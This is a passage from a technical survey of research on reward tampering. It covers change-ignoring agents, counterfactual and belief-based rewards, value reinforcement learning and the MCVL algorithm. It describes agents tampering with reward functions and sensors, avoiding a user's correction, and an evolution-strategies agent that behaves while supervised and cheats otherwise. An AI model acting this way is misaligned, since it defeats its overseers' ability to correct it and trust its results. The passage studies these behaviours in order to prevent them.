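- The reward function is *state-based*: the reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function in force then. Suppose the present function amounts to "score well on whatever function you have tomorrow". Scoring the future with it would bring back the standard objective, along with the incentive to tamper.

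If all three assumptions hold, Everitt and colleagues conclude in Claim 2 that the only instrumental goal a change-planning agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is stronger, stating that a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all. This claim needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because a change-ignoring agent plans as if it would never observe later reward functions.

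Everitt and colleagues admit that the assumptions will often hold only partly. A reward function stored on a company server is hardly private if staff read it and change their behaviour in response. Neither design prevents the agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function, which requires a different remedy.

### Learning a reward function the agent cannot steer

A change-ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. It may spend an hour on work even when it could have guessed that its user would cancel that work. To prepare without resisting, an agent can treat the user's corrections as evidence about what the task is. This creates a new risk that the agent will influence the corrections so that they indicate an easier task.

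*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The answer of whichever parent the child asks determines which career is right. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1 whichever career was right, because its total reward would be 9 instead of 1.

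A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it learns. An agent can still gain by manipulating such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the opponent's victory instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

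The stronger condition is that the process be "uninfluenceable", meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover sooner or later but can't change. For example, if the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either one.

### Inferring the intended reward directly

One way to meet this condition is to make the agent maximise the intended reward itself. The agent doesn't know the intended settings $\Theta_*$, so it starts with a probability for each possibility and updates by Bayes' rule as the user provides data D:

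$$P(\Theta_* \mid D, \text{states}, \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\Theta_*)\; P(D, \text{states} \mid \Theta_*, \text{actions})$$

Suppose the agent is on the board with one diamond and two rocks, and thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. Without more information, anything it puts in the goal area scores 0 on average, because the object is as likely to be the wrong kind as the right one. If the agent asks a perfectly reliable user, it can expect 1 per step if the answer is diamonds and 2 if the answer is rocks, or 1.5 on average. So it goes to the user as soon as possible.

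The agent can't expect to bias the user's answer, at least according to its own model. If it trusts the answer to be right 90% of the time, its probability for diamonds will move from 50% to either 90% or 10%. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average stays at 50% whatever the agent does.

Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 4) that, under assumptions like those above, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This goal is usually but not always welcome. In the example, the agent can expect a reward of 1.2 per step if answers are 90% reliable and 1.5 if they are certain. At γ = 0.99, it would gain by spending up to 22 unrewarded steps to make the answer certain, and the calculation does not rule out doing so by forceful interrogation.

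The greater difficulty is the last factor in Bayes' rule, the likelihood. It gives the probability of each piece of data for every task the user might want and every way the agent might behave. The designer has to supply the likelihood because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience how the user's messages relate to that reward.

Other researchers have suggested deriving the likelihood from the assumption that the user acts roughly rationally towards the intended task. Everitt and colleagues object that a likelihood derived this way doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If the agent presses the user's button itself, the press is meaningless under a correct likelihood and the probability stays at 50%, whereas a likelihood that covers only the user's free choices would raise it to 90%. The opposite error is just as serious, because an agent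 that wrongly judges a real correction to be uninformative will ignore it.

A designer can also easily build a change-ignoring agent by mistake. This happens if the agent forms its best guess from the data so far and uses that guess to score the whole future. To plan for what it will learn, the agent has to include the learning that would happen along each imagined future.

### Using the reward function a fixed policy would have led to

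The other approach avoids writing the likelihood by hand. Armstrong and colleagues explain it using the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the message, because the forgery is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

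In general, the designer picks a fixed "safe" policy that barely influences the user. For each plan, the agent predicts what will actually happen. It also works out which reward functions the user would have set if the safe policy had chosen the actions, and scores the actual states with those hypothetical functions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-k-1}R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)\Big]$$

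The safe policy can still do the task badly. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to somebody wearing one. Human staff check 1% of guests, and the robot loses a reward of 1 for each wristband mistake they find. A guest who looks underage has a two-thirds chance of being underage. Giving that guest a wristband carries an expected penalty of less than 0.01, while selling them a drink earns 1, so the robot gives wristbands to everyone.

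Armstrong and O'Rourke change the drink reward so that it depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. This ties the reward to the guest's real age, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The robot doesn't have to actually ask everyone, which would reduce its reward by 1 per guest and be a terrible policy.

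Armstrong and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on a small grid. The mother is further from the start than the father. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the safe policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. The ordinary learner accepts the answer of whichever parent it reaches first, and if it asks neither, it weights the two careers equally.

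| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

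In the row where both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner can predict the answer and avoids hearing it. It scores 4.9 by its own measure, because it still counts half the value of the money. The low score in the row with all combinations is weaker evidence, since it depends on the decision to treat the mother as right whenever the parents disagree.

For the full version of this design, Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 5) that the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. The claim depends on all three assumptions. The agent can learn how its user sets reward functions, so the designer doesn't have to specify the likelihood, but this works only if the user would follow the same learnable rules in the hypothetical world as in the real one. As with direct learning, the calculations can also take a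 lot of computation.

The agent may also ignore a real correction that the safe policy would never have prompted. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner changes its reward function to protect the other vases. If it had followed a safe policy of standing beside the owner, no vase would have broken and the owner would have changed nothing, so the robot may carry on as before. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable where people want actual control over the agent. For that case they suggest rewarding the robot for drinks only when staff have checked the guest at random, which the robot can't arrange.

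Armstrong and colleagues point out that all such methods share a limitation. If people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so a process the agent can't influence has to be right in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### The designs on the rocks-and-diamonds board

The board's first reward function wrongly gives reward for rocks until the user corrects it. The table lists the reward per step once the objects are in place, again assuming one diamond and two rocks.

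| Agent | What it does | Goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Steps once on the diamond tile | All three | 3 | −1 |
| Change-planning | Avoids the user and both tiles | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Change-ignoring | Walks past the user and accepts the correction | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user to learn the task | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
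| Counterfactual | Works out what the user would have set | One diamond | 1, or −1 if it never visits the user | 1 |

The change-planning agent never rewrites its reward function to earn more, yet it performs worse on the intended task than the agent that does. It would do anything to avoid the user, even stand still forever, because once corrected it would gather the diamond, which its present reward function scores at −1 per step. It has this preference at every γ above zero. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, though the agent does it to keep its reward function rather than to improve it.

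The change-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of where the user stands. It has no incentive to find the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks until the user came over. It would also cross the diamond tile if the tile lay on its shortest route. The direct learner depends on knowing that the user's answer is trustworthy, and it would learn nothing from a source it knew to be unreliable.

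The counterfactual agent in this example has already learned how the user makes updates, and under its safe policy it would go to the user and stay there. It can therefore gather the diamond without visiting the user. The uncorrected reward function would then give it a reward of −1, the lowest observed reward in the table, even though it is doing exactly what the user wants.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs. The agent would learn from its user by one of the uninfluenceable methods but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. This partly answers the complaint that everything must be right in advance, although the agent would have no reason to seek the replacement either.

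### DeepMind's experiment

Everitt and colleagues report only one direct test, the gridworld with the pushable word, where their redesigned agent collected far more diamonds than the standard one. The redesigned agent learns two value functions instead of planning with a model. One is for the number of rocks in the goal area and the other is for the number of diamonds, and the agent maximises whichever matches its present reward function. Pushing the word puts no extra diamonds in the goal area, so it can't raise the value for diamonds, and the agent had no reason to push it.

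The first reward function is correct in this version, unlike the one on the board with the user. An agent that protected its reward function and an agent that ignored changes to it would both have gathered diamonds, so we can't tell from the experiment which is better at accepting correction. The designers also told the agent exactly which two quantities could matter. Everitt and colleagues believe that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert and that model-free ones may be harder. Later work applies the idea to deep learning by screening the experience the agent learns from.

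### Which algorithms ignore interference

A designer may get the change-ignoring or change-planning part of the design simply by choosing a learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action somebody may override, for example by pressing an off switch. They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa, a related value-based method. All three move the estimate for an action towards the reward plus γ times the value of a next action, but they use different next actions:

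- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action that the agent's own policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, after any override.

The first two algorithms leave overrides out of their calculations, and Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough exploration, both converge to the values for a world without overrides. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account, but in some environments its equations have no solution. Evolution strategies take everything into account because they keep whichever policies get the most reward.

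In one test, the agent could work in a simulation or in reality. The reward was 2 for completing the real task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw, compared with 0 and 1 for the same choices in simulation. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. The table also gives results from two older gridworlds, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that makes the agent's later moves erratic.

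| Algorithm | Behaviour under the supervisor | Reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Cheats openly in reality | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Cheats openly in reality | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in the simulation and cheats there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in simulation, cheats in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

Each algorithm produced the same behaviour under the supervisor in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. Evolution strategies found a policy that deceives the supervisor.

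No algorithm both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. The designer can get both results by changing which action the agent learns from in each game. In the whisky game, the agent should learn from the action it chose, so that drunkenness counts as part of the environment. In the off-switch game, it should learn from the action actually carried out. This works only when the interference depends on the chosen action and not on the whole policy.

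Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that some versions of Sarsa naturally plan for changes to the reward function and that Q-learning naturally ignores them. This is plausible, but overriding an action isn't the same as changing a reward function. Ordinary Q-learning also isn't safe from tampering, because although it ignores overrides, it still learns from whatever reward it receives. With enough exploration, it would learn to step on the diamond tile. To remove that incentive, the designer also has to score its experience with the present reward function. Langlois and Everitt did not test policy-gradient methods such as PPO, so their results don't show how the usual training of language models compares.

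## Basing reward on the agent's history or beliefs

An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate future outcomes gains nothing by replacing that function, but it can still gain by falsifying the function's inputs. On the fake-diamond board, the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. An honest agent gets 1 per step for the one real diamond, while an agent with four fakes on its lens gets 4. At γ = 0.99, the agent that uses fakes gets a higher return even if it first goes up to 137 steps without reward.

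A reward function that depends only on the agent's latest view cannot prevent this, because a good enough fake looks the same as a real diamond. The reward must therefore depend on something else.

### Rewards computed from the whole history

A history-based reward function takes every action and observation so far as its input:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_t;\, \Theta)$$

Two histories can end with the same picture of four diamonds even if only one includes four visits to the tile that adds fakes. The function can reward one history and not the other.

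Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 7) that if some deterministic policy, meaning one without random choices, reliably does the task, then there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. The history records the agent's actions, so the function can give reward only while all of them match that policy. On the fake-diamond board, it would give reward only if the agent takes one step up and one step right, pushing the real diamond into the goal area, and then stops.

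The claim is of little practical help. A designer who can write this function already knows what the agent should do in every situation, and could more easily program the agent to do it. Designers usually want the agent to find a good policy itself, so the function has to recognise when the task is done, however the agent did it. They can't list all the good histories, because with five choices per step there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. Withholding reward after any visit to the fake-diamond tile would block only that one route.

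There may also be no policy that reliably does the task. If chance affects the outcome, the agent needs observations that give it some information about how the task is going. For example, a robot that can't detect that it has dropped a diamond won't go back for it.

An agent could still replace a history-based reward function, so the designer would have to combine it with one of the designs that remove the incentive to replace it.

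### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner judges their happiness from a mental picture of the house, and watching a film doesn't change that judgement.

In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent keeps a belief state, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict what it will observe next. The reward function reads the belief state instead of the camera image. At step k, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

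$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-k-1}R(B^k_t;\Theta_k)\Big]$$

where $B^k_t$ is the belief that its present predictive model would form at step t.

Suppose the agent has seen the real diamond outside the goal area and has learned that the special tile only adds pictures to its lens. The table shows the reward per step for each plan, once the agent has carried it out and is looking at the goal area.

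| Plan | Reward from latest view | Reward from beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Add four fakes | 4 | 0 |
| Add four fakes, then push the diamond in | 4 | 1 |

When reward is based on the agent's beliefs, the fakes don't increase it. The third plan ends with the same reward as the first but takes longer, so its return is lower for any γ between 0 and 1.

The agent can still believe that the goal area is empty when its camera shows four fake diamonds, because its model also has to predict later pictures. Trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens, and a model that treated the fakes as real would then predict the wrong view. Training the model to predict accurately therefore favours keeping track of the real diamond.

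Falsifying observations can also reduce the agent's reward by depriving it of information. In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its guess matches the switch's position on the next step. An agent that watches the switch can be certain of its guess on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875.

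The agent can also replace its observation with any value. If the reward compared the agent's guess with the observation, the agent could make them match every time and average 1. Hibbard's reward instead uses the agent's estimate of the real switch. An agent that replaces its observation has to guess without seeing the switch, so its average reward falls to 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 87.5 for watching the switch and 50 for falsifying the observation.

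Hibbard notes an exception in a completely predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything and so would neither gain nor lose by blocking its view. He demonstrates the approach with two small examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general.

### When belief-based rewards work

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs works only if those beliefs track the task. Training a model to predict observations gives it no pressure to represent something that will never affect them. If the fakes could never come off the lens, the model might stop representing the real diamond. The designer can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the agent's beliefs clearly show that the task is complete. The agent then has an incentive to check, if it can.

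The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the second. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may be able to get reward by entering them. This is a particular risk with neural networks, whose internal states are hard to interpret.

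Hibbard's proposal has a similar difficulty, because the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer therefore has to describe what matters, for example by giving a person's name, address and photograph. An algorithm then has to find the part of the learned model that matches the description. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps exploring.

Finally, the agent must have no reason to alter its predictive model. Otherwise, it could try to make itself believe that there are four diamonds. The formula above gives no reward for this, because it scores the plan using the present model, which predicts that the goal area will still be empty.

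A change-planning agent may nevertheless want to protect its present model, for the same reason that it protects its reward function. With $\Theta^{PM}$ for the model's settings, the relevant path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3$$

Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It might resist training that would make the model more accurate unless somebody also updated the reward function to match.

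Claim 9 is that a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. This requires the agent to plan as if its present model would choose all its later actions, and not to expect to use later models as evidence about the world. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

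Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler and more serious failures. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This reply is reasonable for large errors, but an agent whose model is accurate enough for most purposes may still mistake a good fake for a diamond. If somebody else taped a picture to the lens without the agent noticing, the agent could receive reward for a task it hadn't done.

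### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Belief-based rewards require the designer to specify which states of the world are good, which is difficult for a vague aim such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that learns which states are good from its rewards. It treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which assigns a true value to every state s. The state includes the condition of the agent's reward sensor.

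The agent makes two predictions about the reward in a state:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r.
- C(r | s) is the probability that r is the state's true value. It is the sum of the prior probabilities C(u) of all the utility functions that give s the value r.

The designer makes sure that these predictions agree when the sensor is intact. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, B gives a reward of 1 with certainty, but C usually doesn't. The agent may take an action a only if, for every state s and every reward r,

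$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to s.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent. In a reduced version, it has two actions. It can make a neutral move with its sensor intact, or lose on purpose and fix the sensor at 1. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Value of neutral position | Value of losing |
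|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Without the condition, the agent loses on purpose. The neutral move is worth 0 under both utility functions. If it loses and observes a reward of 1, only $u_2$ fits the evidence, so it becomes certain that losing is worth 1.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent reward tampering. After a reward of r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s, so the expected utility is always r. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unrestricted agent chooses exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

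With the condition, the agent makes the neutral move. Both B and C predict a reward of 0 for it with certainty. For the other action, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the agent can't take it.

Everitt and Hutter also prove that the value of every permitted action simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in this value, so the agent can't increase the value by changing what the sensor reports. If the agent could also lose with an intact sensor, that action would be permitted, but its value would be 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

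The agent can still learn from its rewards. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Similarly, a permitted action leaves the agent's beliefs about u unchanged on average, although the reward that follows may change them. This is closely related to the principle of "conservation of expected ethics" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which examines why agents that learn their values may manipulate the learning.

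The condition doesn't rule out all tampering. In the neutral position, the agent may fix its sensor at 0, because an intact sensor would report 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter say that this is also permitted in the losing position, but there B(0 | s) would be 1 and C(0 | s) would be 0, so it fails their definition. The conclusion of the example doesn't depend on whether the losing position permits it.

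### What the designer has to supply

The designer needs a predictive model, as for any model-based agent, and a set of possible utility functions with prior probabilities. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or infer from the agent's internal state whether it has tampered.

The hard part is making C agree with B whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the sensor is certainly intact and calculating the prior from the agent's predictions there. In the chess example, if the agent predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 after an honest loss, then $C(u_1)$ must be 2/3. The neutral position wouldn't help, because both utility functions give it the same value.

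They tried this in a small simulation with ten utility functions, five situations and four sensor settings. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior. The ordinary agent always chose a sensor fixed at the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, all of which left the sensor intact with most parameter settings. The simulation is weak evidence for larger problems, because the designers supplied the full list of utility functions and the agent could move directly to any state.

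The designer must also choose carefully which utility functions to include. A function that equates utility with the sensor's reading would fit every observed reward and give the agent a reason to tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest using only functions that don't depend on the sensor's condition, though they think giving the others a low enough prior probability might also prevent the problem.

The condition may be too strict because it applies to every state an action could lead to, however unlikely. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor would jam at 1, the agent might have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate version would work. Their proof also covers only one action and one reward, so it does not involve γ.

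### Comparing the assumptions

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| History-based reward | A function that recognises the finished task from past actions and observations | Some deterministic policy reliably does the task |
| Belief-based reward | A function that recognises the finished task from the agent's beliefs | Beliefs track the task, and the agent has no reason to alter its predictive model |
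| Value reinforcement learning | A prior over utility functions that matches the agent's reward predictions when the sensor is intact | At least one action is permitted, and the sensor is wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with it |

A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can express any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted the history. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which is easier to design or train. Value reinforcement learning is more suitable when the designer can judge results but can't describe the task in advance.

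*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers an agent that doesn't observe its reward directly and can estimate it only through experiments, which may have drawbacks. The paper derives a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy.

### Later criticism of learning from reward

Keeping beliefs unchanged on average doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. The agent could build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that works out what they would say and makes them say the opposite. If the agent thinks the two possible answers are equally likely, neither robot changes the agent's beliefs on average.

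The stricter condition in value reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the chess example were equally likely, and the agent reversed the sign of its sensor before losing. B and C would both assign probability 1/2 to each of the rewards −1 and 1, so the condition would permit the action. The agent would then learn the wrong utility function. It would gain nothing from this in a single step, but it might over several steps, as in the coin-toss chess game of Armstrong and colleagues.

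A reward can also be false without deliberate tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell from its observations alone whether the shower reward or the cake reward is false. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about which rewards are false, no agent can be guaranteed to do well.

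Even strong assumptions may not prevent large losses. In one case, at most two states give false rewards, the agent can move freely, and high-reward states are common. If n states might be affected, the agent can still lose up to 1 − 1/n of true reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.9 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. This worst case is the same whether the agent maximises observed reward or treats it as evidence of the true reward.

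This is consistent with the proof for value reinforcement learning, which assumes that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately changes it, but it shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In the shower example, the robot learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't detect a false reward. If it could also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example by asking somebody in the kitchen, it could detect the error. Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state from at least one place known to be reliable. Otherwise, it needs to be able to check each state from more than twice as many places as there are unreliable ones. With at most two unreliable places, five are enough, because at least three of them will give the correct answer.

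## Screening the experience an agent learns from

The cleaning robot described earlier began to prefer tampering only after a cloth fell on its sensor and it learned from the rewards that followed. If it had discarded those experiences, its estimates would have stayed the same and it would have kept cleaning.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski turn the idea of judging the future by the present reward function into a working learning algorithm, MCVL. Before the agent learns from a surprising reward, it checks whether doing so would make its behaviour worse by its present standards.

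### How the algorithm decides

An experience is one step of interaction: a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. MCVL wraps around an ordinary value-based learner that stores experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The agent also trains a reward model, $\hat R(s,a)$, to predict the observed reward.

When a new experience arrives, the algorithm goes through these steps:

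1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the experience goes straight into the buffer.
2. Otherwise, the agent copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. This gives two forecast policies, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_0$.
3. The agent simulates both policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during scoring.
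4. If $\pi_+$ scores at least as high as $\pi_0$, the experience goes into the buffer. If it scores lower, the agent discards the experience and the environment returns to its starting state.

The score of a simulated run is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

The reward model supplies the first n rewards, and the value estimate $\hat Q$ replaces all later ones. A policy's score, $\hat J(\pi)$, is the average over several runs.

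An early version made only one forecast that included the new experience and compared it with the agent's current policy. The forecast policy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer, so harmful experiences passed the screening. Training a second copy without the experience removes that advantage.

### A box and a spurious reward

Opryshko and colleagues designed a game called Box Moving to demonstrate the algorithm. The agent moves up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in the arrow's direction. The designer wants the box to go up. When it reaches the top, it returns to the centre, so the agent can keep earning reward by alternating between two up-arrows. In the full version, a cell at the bottom also gives a spurious reward of +5, and the agent has to push the box down to keep collecting it.

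Suppose a simplified game in which an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for moving the box up and loses 1 per step for moving it down. An agent that exploits the cell then observes a reward of 5 − 1 = 4 per step. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiment, exploiting the cell yields a discounted return of 80, compared with 20 for moving the box up, so an ordinary learner exploits the cell.

The MCVL agent first practises in a version of the environment without the cell, so its reward model predicts −1 for pushing the box down. When the agent instead observes a reward of 4, this triggers a check that compares two copies of the agent. The copy that trains on this experience learns to exploit the cell, while the other keeps pushing the box up. The experiment's score covers n = 30 steps. The discount weights for these steps add up to 15.7, and the value estimate after them has a weight of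 0.215.

| Forecast policy | First 30 steps | Value estimate after that | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the experience | 15.7 × 1 = 15.7 | 0.215 × 20 = 4.3 | 20.0 |
| With the experience | 15.7 × −1 = −15.7 | 0.215 × 18 = 3.9 | −11.8 |

The second value estimate is 18 because $\hat Q$ estimates the return if the agent pushes the box down once more and then goes back to pushing it up. With n = 1, the scores would therefore be 20.0 and 16.1, and a moderate error in $\hat Q$ could reverse their order. In preliminary tests, Opryshko and colleagues found that much shorter simulations sometimes favoured a policy that stood still and exploited the reward over one that had to cross some low-reward states first.

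The agent discards the experience because the +5 never enters the score. In a control version of the game, where the bonus cell is at the top and doesn't get in the way of moving the box up, the agent accepts every experience and learns the best policy. This shows that the check doesn't reject every surprising reward.

### What the guarantee promises

Write J(π) for the true discounted return of a policy, measured in intended reward. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε for either forecast policy. If the agent accepts an experience, then

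$$J(\pi_+) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_+) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_0) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi_0) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step is the acceptance rule, and each of the other two steps allows an error of up to ε, so accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

This guarantee covers one decision at a time and compares two forecasts rather than the agent before and after learning. It sets no limit on the total loss from a long series of accepted experiences.

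It is also only as good as ε. If the simulation is exact, and either nothing is random or the agent averages over unlimited runs, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest gap between the reward model and the intended reward, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the same gap for the value estimates. At γ = 0.95 and n = 30, a reward error of 0.1 and a value error of 2 give a bound of 2.0, so one accepted experience could reduce a return of 20 by up to 4, or a fifth.

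Both gaps are maximums over all states and actions, including ones the agent has never encountered. A reward model that is accurate everywhere except in one tampered state therefore has a large $\varepsilon_R$. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε isn't guaranteed, but note that the bound is pessimistic because the same networks score both policies and many of their errors cancel.

### Seven tests

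Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with 10 runs each. The gridworld agents used DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, as their base learner, and the robots used TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous movements. They compared MCVL with the base learner alone, an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward, and a policy frozen after the practice stage.

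DeepMind designed two of the gridworlds, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. The last column of the table describes a simpler method without screening, in which the agent keeps learning but takes all its rewards from a reward model frozen after practice.

| Task | Source of undeserved reward | Practice data | Frozen reward model, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays a spurious 5 | Game without the cell | Matches Oracle |
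| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut has a penalty only when a supervisor is there | Supervisor always there | Far below Oracle |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Game without the bucket | Observed return rises, true performance falls |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 | Game without the switch | Matches Oracle |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 | Random movements | Matches Oracle |
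| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed adds a bonus | Random movements | Matches Oracle on average |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | Running fast with the front tip low adds a bonus | Random movements | Matches Oracle |

The switch in Rocks and Diamonds allows reward-function tampering, and the bucket allows reward-input tampering. Reacher's small region represents a button that tampers with the reward function, while the bonuses for Ant and HalfCheetah imitate faulty sensors. Absent Supervisor is closer to a case of exploiting a badly written reward function.

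MCVL ended with true performance comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks, while the base learners pursued the undeserved reward. In HalfCheetah, its average was slightly lower than the Oracle's, but within the margin of error. The frozen policy did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed there simply by refusing to learn. In three gridworlds, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the Oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that rejecting experiences that would greatly change the agent's behaviour makes early learning easier.

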